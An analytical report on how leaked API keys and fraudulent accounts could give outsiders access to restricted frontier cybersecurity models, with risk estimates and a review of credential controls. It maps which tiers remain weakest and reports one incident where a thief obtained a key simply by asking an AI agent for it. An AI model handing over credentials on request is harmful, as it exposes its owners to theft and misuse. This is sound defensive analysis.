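| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organizations with separate approval | OpenAI's most specialized cybersecurity model | API key, by default only from registered internet addresses |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Fewer blocks on defensive work | API key that expires within seven days, until December 15 |
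| Anthropic Red Team Access and Specialized Access | Organizations | Fewer blocks on authorized attacks | No API keys |
| Google Fairwind | Selected organizations | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | User-level authentication |

OpenAI announced the Blue and Red tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company gets access after Persona verifies the business, OpenAI reviews its eligibility, and an owner of the company's account switches on the approved tier for a particular project.

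Companies in the Red tier also have to use single sign-on, which makes employees log in through the company's own identity system. That protects employees' logins but not API keys.

The rules for API keys are strictest for the most capable model. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity and GPT-5.6 Cyber "High", one level lower. By default, it requires requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from registered internet addresses, but its instructions don't list this requirement for GPT-5.6 Cyber. A thief with a key from a Red project could therefore probably use GPT-5.6 Cyber from anywhere, unless the customer had added its own restriction. The same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's general flagship, which refuses fewer requests in that tier.

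That makes Daybreak Red the clearest current example of a vetted tier that a leaked API key could give access to. No public case shows that this has happened. OpenAI makes such a leak less likely by forbidding members to use the program in products for their customers. If members follow this rule, their keys should never end up in a public website or app. Keys could still leak through GitHub, an employee's computer or a gateway, and OpenAI's quick revocation covers only leaks on GitHub.

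Anthropic relies much less on API keys. Anthropic says that where it doesn't accept them, people use a login session and software uses a short-lived token from the customer's identity system. A thief could still steal a session or a token, but couldn't get in with most of the keys counted on GitHub and websites.

Anthropic also limits how many people can use each tier. Red Team Access covers up to 75 people per organization and Specialized Access up to 25, and every administrator counts toward the total. If an organization goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose that access until it removes someone. The cap limits how many employees could lose a credential, but it doesn't show whether an outsider is using one.

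Some of the other protections depend on customers doing what they say they do. Anthropic asks organizations applying to the upper tiers to attest that they use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks. It reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government, but a careless applicant to the other tiers could attest to measures it doesn't fully carry out.

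Google launched its Fairwind Program in September 2026 with more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Members may give access only to their internal security teams. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* adds that members must authenticate each user, use a phishing-resistant second login factor, and track which employees use the model. Those rules seem to exclude a shared key like Google's old ones, which identified only a project to bill. Google doesn't say what credential a member's unattended software would use, so it isn't clear whether a stolen one would be enough to gain access.

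Customers can also reach some of these models through cloud companies, which use different credentials. OpenAI offers Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock, and Anthropic lets members link accounts at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Anthropic's ban on API keys is a setting on the website where its own API customers manage their accounts. The risk on a linked cloud account depends on the cloud's credentials and how the customer has set them up. An ordinary AWS access key can work for years if nobody replaces it.

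Anthropic has limited its security program on Bedrock because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of automatically flagged requests that the program normally requires. For now, only organizations with an exemption from data retention can use the program there. Their prompts would be the hardest to examine if a key were stolen.

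## Estimating how often a leak defeats a restriction

Probably between one in 2,300 and one in 12 of the frontier-model keys exposed on public GitHub let a stranger make real use of a model. Almost all of those keys give access to models that anyone can buy, and there is too little evidence to estimate how often a leaked key gives access to a restricted one. For restricted models, it is more useful to estimate the chance that at least one key leaks, which can be high even when each key is fairly unlikely to leak. Leaked keys add little access to public models, because fraudulent accounts and resellers already provide it on a large scale.

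### Multiplying the steps

A leaked key leads to dangerous use of something closed only if several things happen in turn. The expected number of such cases in a year is a product:

N = K × L × T × U × C × D

- K is the number of keys exposed in a year.
- L is the share that are live.
- T is the share of live keys that a thief tries before revocation.
- U is the share of those that a thief uses for more than a test.
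- C is the share of those that open something closed to the thief.
- D is the share of those users who have dangerous aims, such as attacking other people's computers.

The table gives a low and a high case for keys to closed frontier models on public GitHub.

| Factor | Low | Left (low) | High | Left (high) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: exposed in a year | 255,000 | 255,000 | 638,000 | 638,000 | Measured total, inferred share |
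| L: live | 8.8% | 22,000 | 15% | 96,000 | Measured, but for mixed credentials |
| T: tried in time | 5% | 1,100 | 80% | 77,000 | Inferred |
| U: used beyond a test | 10% | 110 | 70% | 54,000 | Inferred from a few decoys |
| C: open something closed | 1% | 1 | 30% | 16,000 | Unknown |
| D: dangerous aims | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 1% | 160 | Unknown |

K is 20% to 50% of the AI secrets that GitGuardian counted in 2025, and L comes from GitGuardian's checks of mixed credentials. The estimate leaves out keys stolen from gateways and infected machines, because nobody publishes a yearly count of them. This gap is serious because those keys are more likely to belong to large companies.

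T depends mostly on the provider. The low value is for keys that GitHub reports and the provider disables within a minute, since thieves will rarely get to them first. The high value is for keys that nobody reports. When GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2025, 77% still worked, so thieves had plenty of time to try most of them. But few of those credentials were model keys, and the high value also depends on thieves trying nearly every key that stays live. They may not, since only two of the six keys that CyberDesserts planted on its decoy server raised an alert.

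There is little evidence about U. OffSeq's account of an MCP server left open as a decoy mentions three stolen keys that thieves used on AWS, in two cases to call AI models. Cabra reported hundreds of attempts to run models with Entro's keys, but CyberDesserts reported none with its own. U could be higher for model keys than the AWS experiments suggest, because an AWS key can open many services, while a stolen OpenAI key is useful for little except running models.

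C is a guess. An ordinary stolen key defeats a restriction only if the provider has banned the thief or the thief lives in an excluded country. Sysdig proved one such case, the student in Russia, but most prompts don't show where the person writing them is.

D is also a guess, though it is not zero. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims, which CyberScoop identifies as European political parties. The report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the only case involving Fable or Mythos-class models was one of distillation, so the hacktivist's keys probably gave access only to models that the public could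 buy. We also can't calculate a percentage from one known case without knowing how many other people used stolen keys in those months.

Multiplying all the factors together gives a range from one case every 9,000 years to about three a week. The range is exaggerated because it sets every factor to its extreme at once, but even a range a thousand times narrower would do little to help someone decide how to protect a model.

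Stopping the multiplication after U gives a more useful estimate, which is that thieves make real use of between 110 and 54,000 keys a year, or between one in 2,300 and one in 12 of those exposed. Each of these keys gets someone past the payment and identity checks. The true figure for OpenAI and Anthropic keys is probably in the lower part of the range, because both companies disable the keys that GitHub reports to them.

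### Keys to models that the public can't use

C can also mean the share of keys that open a model closed to nearly everyone. Only leaks of xAI keys provide a rough basis for estimating this share. GitGuardian counted 6,273 such leaks in 2025, and one key leaked that year, equal to about 0.016% of that count, is known to have opened models that appeared to be unreleased.

If the same share applied to every provider, thieves would make real use of a privileged key between once every 56 years and nine times a year. Both figures could easily be wrong, because other leaks of privileged keys may have gone unreported and xAI may have been unusually careless. The calculation also does not account for the possibility that thieves prefer privileged keys to students' keys.

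That last assumption may be the weakest. Multiplying averages is valid only if each share stays the same regardless of the earlier steps. Suppose one key in a thousand is privileged and one thief in a thousand is dangerous. If thieves get keys at random, one stolen key in a million is a privileged key in dangerous hands. If dangerous thieves look for privileged keys and get half of them, the figure is one in 2,000. The attackers who targeted METR in May 2026 may have been looking for this kind of access.

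### Which factor moves the result most

Changing D from its low to its high value multiplies the result by 100. The same change multiplies it by 30 for C, 16 for T and 7 for U. Most of the published research is about K and L, which together change the result by a factor of only about four, so another scan of GitHub would do little to settle how dangerous leaks are. Providers could narrow the range much more by publishing how many stolen keys thieves used and how many of those had special access.

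These swings are large because C and D are so uncertain. That doesn't make C and D the best factors to reduce, because the estimate multiplies the factors together and halving any one of them halves the result. A provider that halves the share of keys tried in time achieves as much as one that somehow halves the share of dangerous thieves.

### When one breach is enough

A yearly count or a percentage is a sensible measure of stolen computing time, because a provider that prevents 99.5% of such theft prevents roughly 99.5% of the loss. Either is a poor measure when one thief with one key could do severe and irreversible harm, because keeping the other keys safe doesn't undo that harm.

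Suppose customers hold 500 privileged keys, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. The chance that none leaks is 0.995 multiplied by itself 500 times, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%

These inputs are illustrative, because no provider publishes how many privileged keys are in use and nobody has measured how often they leak. The table shows how the result changes with the number of keys and the leak rate.

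| Privileged keys in use | 0.05% yearly chance each | 0.5% each | 2% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 22% | 64% |
| 500 | 22% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 92% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

When each key is unlikely to leak, the chance of at least one leak depends almost entirely on the expected number of leaks, which is the number of keys multiplied by the chance that each one leaks. With 500 keys, getting the yearly chance of any leak below 5% would require a chance of about 0.01% per key, one-fiftieth of that in the example.

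For a leak to breach the restriction, someone must also use the key before the provider revokes it. If thieves do this with one leaked privileged key in ten, the yearly chance of at least one breach falls from 92% to 22%. Over five years, it rises to 71%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because one accident can expose many keys. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to the secrets that customers had stored with applications on its site. Kenney and colleagues caution that the disclosure doesn't show that the intruder copied or used every secret, but customers had to treat them all as exposed. If 50 organizations hold ten privileged keys each, and each organization has a 0.5% chance a year of losing all ten together, the annual chance of any leak is 22% instead of 92%. The expected number of leaked keys is still 2.5 a year, because leaks are rarer but larger.

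A few careless customers could also account for most of the risk. GitGuardian found 1,834 serious leaks by developers associated with 13 consulting firms, and five of the firms accounted for 72% of the leaks. If 50 of the 500 privileged keys each had a 5% chance of leaking and the rest had none, the chance of at least one leak would still be about 92%, but the provider could remove nearly all the danger by dealing with those 50.

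An average can also hide how much access a single key gives. Demir and colleagues checked which code repositories 119 exposed GitHub tokens could reach. The tokens reached 9,720 in total, an average of about 82 each, but one reached 3,496 and some reached none. Access may well be just as uneven among leaked model keys, with thousands that open ordinary models and a few that open something restricted.

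### Access through fraudulent accounts

Leaked keys matter less if the people who use them could easily have gained access another way. The best-documented alternative is opening fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 such accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts also bypassed its location restrictions.

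The companies got access through commercial proxy services. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, nearly as many as the low estimate of live frontier-model keys exposed on GitHub in a year. It mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Later campaigns were larger. In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the totals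 can't be added. The May to July traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. These figures show that the number of accounts is a poor guide to how much someone uses them, and the same is true of leaked keys.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. But other American organizations describe the same practice. Lawfare quotes a White House memo about "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and reports that OpenAI and Google also said they had been victims.

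Stolen keys are part of this trade, but nobody has published what share they make up. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists illegally obtained API keys alongside fraudulent accounts and stolen credit cards. According to MeriTalk, US security agencies said the companies spread their activity across model providers, cloud platforms and services that combine several APIs. If providers revoked every leaked key, the distillers could make more use of their other sources of access.

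A fraudulent account doesn't always hide its user. Anthropic says it used metadata (information about a request other than its text) to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Shared payment methods also helped to link DeepSeek's accounts. A thief with a stolen key leaves no payment trail of their own, but their requests still carry metadata. Anthropic had a huge amount of traffic to compare in these campaigns, though, and someone who sends a hundred prompts on a stolen key would leave much less.

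Fraud may also get people into programs for vetted users. Anthropic says people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programs for education, security research and startups, and it has since strengthened verification for all three. It doesn't say whether any of these accounts could use a model or ability closed to the public. If some could, a false application to a security program may be a more realistic threat to a restricted tier than a leaked key.

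### Resellers and what they really sell

Someone who doesn't want to open a false account can buy access from a person who has. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to official models in restricted regions without saying where they get it. They examined papers from two AI conferences held in 2024 and found 92 projects whose code called language models. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow API.

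A wider search found 17 such services in 187 academic papers. Most of the researchers who wrote them worked at institutions in places such as China, where providers restrict access. Location rules therefore fail routinely, and many of the people who get around them are researchers doing ordinary work. That supports a fairly high value for C and a low one for D.

Buyers don't always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting method, which identifies a model from its answers, to test 24 combinations of service and model from only three of the services, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. The researchers note that a fingerprint can't prove which model gave an answer. Still, some people who think they have got past a restriction are probably using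 a weaker model, so counting a reseller's customers overstates how many people get access to a frontier model.

Leaked keys don't seem to be the resellers' main source. Willison (2026), summarizing an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists free trials, companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots and sometimes stolen credit cards. Okta describes sellers who exploit free credits and cloud companies' startup discounts. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes specialists who open accounts in bulk, supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, or create fake identities. Some sellers share one subscription among several people or sell other customers' unused allowances. Google believes that at least one cheap service runs on stolen keys, but the trade has so many other sources that it could continue without them.

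Criminals also give some access away. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analyzes data from 5,871 infected machines, which a seller posted in August 2026 to attract paying subscribers. The data included passwords, session tokens and API keys, with a ChatGPT session from at least one machine. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists exposed keys as one of four ways to use a model for free.

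### Open-weight models as a substitute

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. A stolen key to a public closed model therefore gives a person with dangerous aims only the extra ability gained in those months, and the provider's safeguards may still block the request or its monitoring may detect it.

A restriction only has to work until an open-weight model can do the same dangerous task. If that takes six months, a leak after that date changes little. In the example with 500 keys, the chance of at least one leak is 71% in six months, compared with 92% in a year. If thieves can use one leaked key in ten, the chance that they use at least one in those six months is 12%. The lag of open-weight models in hacking or biology matters more than their overall lag, and the two could differ considerably.

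Access to closed models may also shorten the delay. Mahmood said in written testimony to a US congressional committee that Chinese developers use fraudulent accounts to collect training data and create near-frontier models. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing their weights would spread dangerous abilities beyond any government's control. If the weights are published, revoking the keys or accounts used for distillation comes too late, because the new model no longer depends on them.

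It is unclear how much of these companies' progress comes from distillation rather than their own research. But one ordinary key with low rate limits contributes almost nothing to distillation. A large company's key, or hundreds of keys from a gateway, could contribute more.

### What leaked keys add

There is a strong case that leaked keys hardly matter for public models. Anyone in a supported country can pay for access, people elsewhere can use a reseller, and a well-funded company can run thousands of false accounts. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report may have wanted stolen keys to save money or avoid giving a name, but could presumably have reached the same models another way.

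A simple formula shows why the answer differs for restricted models. Suppose a determined person has a chance *r* of getting access without leaked keys and an independent chance *k* of getting it with one. Leaked keys then raise the person's overall chance by

k × (1 − r)

In an invented example, *r* might be 95% and *k* 50% for a public model. Leaked keys would then add only 2.5 percentage points to the person's chance of access, because the person would probably have access by another route anyway. For a restricted model, *r* might be 2% and *k* 1%, and leaked keys would add 0.98 points. The person is 50 times less likely to get a leaked key to the restricted model, yet such keys add nearly 40% as much to the chance of access.

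Using a leaked key provides anonymity, which is an advantage even for public models, particularly for someone who lacks the skill to build a convincing false identity. It protects a thief best when they send few requests from an IP address that can't be linked to them. A reseller's customer or the user of a stolen ChatGPT session also avoids giving the provider a name, so revoking leaked keys would make anonymous access less convenient but wouldn't end it.

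The stronger reason to worry is that a key can give a thief access to a tier for which they could never have qualified. A false name is much less useful there, because applicants may have to pass a business check and a review of their work. In the xAI leak, a key to closed models stayed public for two months, and OpenAI's Daybreak Red tier still accepts API keys. But people can also reach restricted models without a leaked key, and the outsiders who reached Mythos in April 2026 used a contractor's access. No leaked API key is known to have given anyone comparable access to a restricted model for hacking.

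## Making a leaked key less useful

Revoking a key helps only once someone knows it has leaked. Customers and providers can also limit in advance which models a key can access, how much it can spend, where it works and how long it lasts. Spending caps mostly limit financial losses. A restricted model is better protected if the provider also requires a second secret that the thief doesn't have. All of these controls are much weaker against a thief who has taken over the machine that uses the key.

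### Limiting which models a key can call

A leaked key is less useful to a thief if it works only with the models its program needs. OpenAI's *Model, tool, and data controls with Terraform* describes two ways for customers to set this limit for a whole project: an allowlist, which permits only the listed models, and a denylist, which permits every available model except those listed. The allowlist is safer because a denylist permits each new model until someone adds it to the list.

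Customers can also restrict a single key to certain kinds of request, such as reading data without changing it. But OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* explains that a new key has full permissions by default, so a developer in a hurry will probably create one that can do everything its project allows.

The xAI key that leaked in March 2025 gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. If the employee needed only two of them, a key limited to those two would have kept the rest from being exposed. Such a limit worked a year later, when a key stolen from METR didn't give access to unreleased models.

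OpenAI requires some of this separation for Daybreak, its program for vetted security work. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in the default project that every customer starts with, so only keys from a separate project can use it. A key leaked from the same company's customer chatbot therefore shouldn't give access to Daybreak. For some models, each request must also explicitly include the Daybreak setting. This prevents accidental use, but someone with a stolen Daybreak key can include the setting too.

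The main drawback of limiting a key to a list of models is upkeep, since a program that moves to a new model fails until someone updates the list. The limit also can't protect the one key that needs access to the restricted model.

### Spending caps and alerts

OpenAI's hard spending limits are monthly and apply to either one project or a whole organization. Spending can slightly exceed the limit because enforcement takes some time.

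The thief who used the Mexican developers' key spent about $1,700 an hour. A hard monthly cap of $500, well above the developers' usual bill, would have stopped the theft within about 18 minutes and saved them nearly $82,000. METR couldn't cap the key it lost, but it has since added spending alerts where it can and begun monitoring its keys for unusual use.

A hard limit also stops the owner's programs until someone raises it or the next month begins, so a thief can cause an outage by using up the limit. Companies that sell a product built on the model may reasonably prefer an alert, although the thief can keep using the key until someone responds.

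Owners may also be wrong about whether their limit blocks requests or only sends alerts. Willison (2024) quoted OpenAI's notice that it would reject requests once a project went over its monthly budget. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quoted different wording, under which requests continued and the budget only triggered alerts. Customers now have to switch on the hard limit.

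Caps do little for access restrictions, because a few dollars' worth of dangerous questions fits under any cap that leaves the account usable.

### Accepting requests only from known addresses

With an IP allowlist, a key works only from internet addresses the customer has registered. OpenAI rejects requests from any other address, even if the key is valid, according to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*. Any API customer with the right permissions can set up a list of up to 50 addresses or ranges. Anthropic offers allowlists only on its Enterprise plan, according to Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*.

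An allowlist would have made the xAI key nearly useless to strangers who could read it on GitHub. It could also have prevented the theft from METR. If METR had registered only its own servers, the key would not have worked on the researcher's rented server, and the researcher would have had to ask for an exception or run the agents somewhere safer. METR has since tightened its written policy on putting credentials on outside machines, and an allowlist would enforce that policy automatically.

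Allowlists work well for programs that always send requests from the same place. They're awkward for staff who work from home. If a company forgets to list its backup site, its programs may be unable to reach the model during an emergency. OpenAI advises testing an allowlist on an unimportant project first.

An allowlist can also let in more traffic than a company intends. If the company lists an IP range that it shares with other customers of a VPN or cloud service, a thief may be able to rent an address in that range. At OpenAI, a project's own list replaces the organization's list instead of adding to it, so a permissive project list can override a strict organization-wide one.

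### Tokens that expire within the hour

The controls so far leave a permanent secret in place. Workload identity federation removes it. (A workload is a running program, such as the contract-summarising tool.) Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* sets out the exchange:

1. The system that runs the program, such as a cloud service, gives it a signed identity token.
2. The program sends this token to Anthropic.
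3. Anthropic checks the signature and compares the token's details with rules the customer has set.
4. Anthropic returns an access token, which the program uses like an API key and replaces before it expires.

The customer can set the access token's lifetime from one minute to 24 hours. The default is an hour, though Anthropic's setup wizard suggests ten minutes. Anthropic made the method generally available in June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar exchange.

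Expiry matters most when people forget to revoke a leaked key. LiteLLM's staff never revoked their leaked master key, and an attacker used it 136 days later. A one-hour token would have expired within an hour of the leak.

The method takes work to set up, and a hobbyist running a script on a laptop may have no system that can verify the script's identity. Companies that already run programs on a large cloud service have most of what they need.

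A company that migrates may also keep using its permanent API key without realizing it. If the old key is still in a program's settings, Anthropic's software uses it instead of the new method, and the program keeps running normally. Anthropic therefore tells customers to remove the old key everywhere and then delete it.

By default, Anthropic's short-lived tokens have the same access to the workspace as an ordinary key, so a stolen one can do just as much until it expires. Anthropic also warns that the method is only as secure as the system that issues the identity tokens. Many companies use GitHub to issue them, and the LiteLLM attacker had the GitHub owner's permissions. An intruder with that much control could probably have had GitHub issue an identity token to a malicious program.

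### Tokens that need proof of a cryptographic key

A token that expires in an hour is still a bearer credential, so anyone who steals it can use it until it expires. A bound token works only for a client that can prove it holds a particular cryptographic key.

One way to make a leaked key less useful is DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), defined in the internet standard RFC 9449. The program creates a private key and a matching public key, and the provider puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token. With each request, the program sends a short proof that states the time and the address it is calling, signed with the private key. The provider checks the signature against the fingerprint. The private key never leaves the program's machine, so a thief who has copied only the token can't sign a new proof.

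Mutual TLS does a similar job when the connection is made. TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, normally requires only the server to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.

According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, any API customer can require requests to include an accepted certificate as well as the usual key or token. A customer can therefore protect an old permanent key without replacing it, because someone who found the key on GitHub would also need an accepted certificate to use it.

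OpenAI's tokens aren't strictly bound and don't use DPoP. OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* explains that OpenAI checks the token and the certificate separately, so a token obtained with one certificate also works with any other that the customer's rules accept. This hardly helps a stranger who has no accepted certificate, but it could help an intruder who steals a token from a well-protected program and a certificate from a poorly protected one at the same company.

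If the customer keeps the private key in a file next to the API key, a thief who copies the folder gets both. AWS access keys have the same weakness, since thieves often copy the secret part from files. Special hardware can store a private key so that nobody can copy it, and at least one of OpenAI's software development kits supports this.

Certificates are also the most laborious of these controls. Customers have to issue and renew them, and keep both old and new ones working during the change. OpenAI doesn't check the public lists of revoked certificates, so a customer who loses a private key has to change its own settings to block it. Customers also can't combine mutual TLS with OpenAI's private network connection from Azure.

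### The same leak under three kinds of credential

The table shows how long a thief could use a leaked credential if the company didn't notice the leak for three weeks, as happened at METR. The figures assume that no provider revokes the credential automatically, that the token leaks at a random point in its one-hour lifetime, and that the bound token's private key doesn't leak with it.

| What the thief does | Permanent key | One-hour token | Bound token |
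|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it from a server and tries it 10 seconds later | 3 weeks | About 30 minutes on average | No time |
| Finds it on GitHub and tries it after 17 minutes | 3 weeks | About 15 minutes on average | No time |
| Finds it on a website and tries it after 3 days | 18 days | No time | No time |
| Takes over the company's machine | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |

The 15-minute average includes the 28% of cases in which the token has expired before the thief tries it.

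At the rate METR's thief used credits, three weeks of access is worth $600,000 and half an hour about $600, so the one-hour token prevents nearly all the theft of computing time. It protects a restricted model much less, because half an hour is plenty of time to send a hundred dangerous questions. For that kind of misuse, cutting access from three weeks to 30 minutes helps less than eliminating the last 30 minutes would.

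The one-hour figures also assume a single leak. If a server keeps exposing the file where a program stores its current token, a thief can steal a new one every hour. Anthropic partly guards against a related attack by accepting most identity tokens only once, so a thief who copies one of these after the program has exchanged it can't use it.

In the last row, the thief controls the machine and doesn't need to copy anything, because they can send requests from it using its address, certificate and supply of new tokens. The thief in METR's case could have done this, because they had installed a login key to get back into the researcher's server.

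Binding would still have made that theft harder. The thief would have had to send three weeks of heavy traffic through one small server, where it might have stood out, and would have lost access when METR shut the server down. A copied permanent key keeps working after the company cleans the machine, until someone revokes the key.

### Keeping the key away from an AI agent

In the METR incident, the thief got the key by asking an AI agent for it. An agent can't reveal a key it never had, so some companies now keep keys in a vault, a separate program that adds the key to a request after the agent writes the request.

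Kenney and colleagues tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic AI. They ran code in the environment an agent would use and searched places such as settings and files for the key. They also sent requests to unrelated websites to see whether the vault would attach the key to them. All 16 checks passed, including one that a permitted request to GitHub still worked. The researchers describe the study as small, and 16 checks by the vendor can't show how well the vault would withstand a determined attacker.

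A vault doesn't reduce what a key is allowed to do. If METR had used one, the thief couldn't have taken the key, but could still have told the agent to keep calling the model.

Anthropic goes further with some Mythos 5 access by withholding the model itself. Users instead get security products built on the model, which return a specific result, such as a repair for a flaw, and don't let users send the model arbitrary prompts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that direct access carries the most risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model. A stolen login to such a product should be much less useful than a stolen key to the model. It could still help a thief, who could submit someone else's code and learn from the repair where the flaw was. This approach doesn't suit people who test defenses by attacking them, since they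 need to direct the model themselves.

### Checking the person again

A provider can also require users of a restricted model to prove their identity more than once. From June 1, 2026, individual members of OpenAI's security program who used the most permissive models had to turn on stronger login protection, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. By October 1, existing members also needed a physical security key, according to OpenAI. A member whose setup lapses can lose access and has to go through OpenAI's identity check again.

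These rules are hard on honest users too. Recovering an account involves a 48-hour wait, and someone who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account for good.

Unattended programs don't log in, but a provider could require a person to pass a check each time a program's key needs renewing. Anthropic's lowest vetted tier comes close to this because its keys expire after seven days and somebody has to keep replacing them.

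Repeated checks might not have kept the outsiders away from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Requiring a physical security key at every login might have stopped most of the group, if each member logged in separately. But one member reportedly had a contractor's access and would have passed the check.

### What the providers offer and what they require

The large cloud companies mostly supply the identities that programs exchange for access. AWS can issue identity tokens that a program exchanges for OpenAI access, according to OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS*. Microsoft's Azure does the same through managed identities, which OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* describes as a way to avoid storing long-lived secrets. Anthropic accepts identities from AWS, Microsoft and Google. Google Cloud gives short-lived credentials for its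 own services to programs that connect by mutual TLS, according to its *Workload Identity Federation with X.509 certificates*.

In the table, a dash marks a point that these sources don't settle.

| Company | Short-lived credentials for programs | Proof of a cryptographic key | Required for restricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Optional certificate, checked separately from the token | Registered addresses by default for GPT-6 Cyber, and company login for Daybreak Red |
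| Anthropic | Yes, for up to 24 hours | – | No API keys in the two upper tiers |
| Google | Yes, on Google Cloud | Certificate, to obtain the credential | A login for each user in the Fairwind Program |
| AWS | Issues identity tokens that OpenAI and Anthropic accept | Signed requests, but thieves can copy the secret | OpenAI's own approval for Daybreak on Bedrock |
| Microsoft | Issues identity tokens that OpenAI and Anthropic accept | – | – |

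OpenAI offers the widest choice of controls but makes most of them optional. A company in Daybreak Red could require certificates, register its IP addresses and use one-hour tokens, or it could call GPT-5.6 Cyber with a permanent key from anywhere. Anthropic has removed that choice in its upper tiers. Its approach better suits a provider worried about its least careful customers, because they are unlikely to switch on optional protections.

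### What guidance and contracts ask for

Much of this also appears in published guidance on credentials in AI systems. Kenney and colleagues summarize advice from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. OWASP recommends giving each credential the fewest permissions it needs and keeping tokens away from the model. Its list of risks for MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, includes long-lived tokens and keys written into code. Kenney and colleagues also cite the US standards agency NIST, which warns in its generative AI profile about prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile instructions redirect a model.

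This advice is mainly for companies that build with AI and want to protect their own data and accounts. It treats a stolen key as a danger to its owner. A stolen key can also give someone access to a model they could never have qualified for, and their use of it may harm people who have no connection to the owner.

The providers' own rules come closer to addressing that problem. OpenAI's contract for its security program counts API keys among a customer's approved credentials and forbids sharing them, or the abilities they unlock, with third parties. The customer must also compensate OpenAI if a third party wins a claim over credential use that broke the terms. OpenAI can demand further documents at any time as a condition of continued access, so it has the right to repeat its checks. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that each of the roughly 150 organizations it was adding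 to its Mythos Preview program would have to meet its security requirements before getting access.

OpenAI's contract treats a stolen customer key as a route to misuse, but it deals with the risk mainly by making the customer liable. Liability gives a careful company a reason to turn on certificates and address limits, but it doesn't stop a thief who already has a key from a company that was careless.
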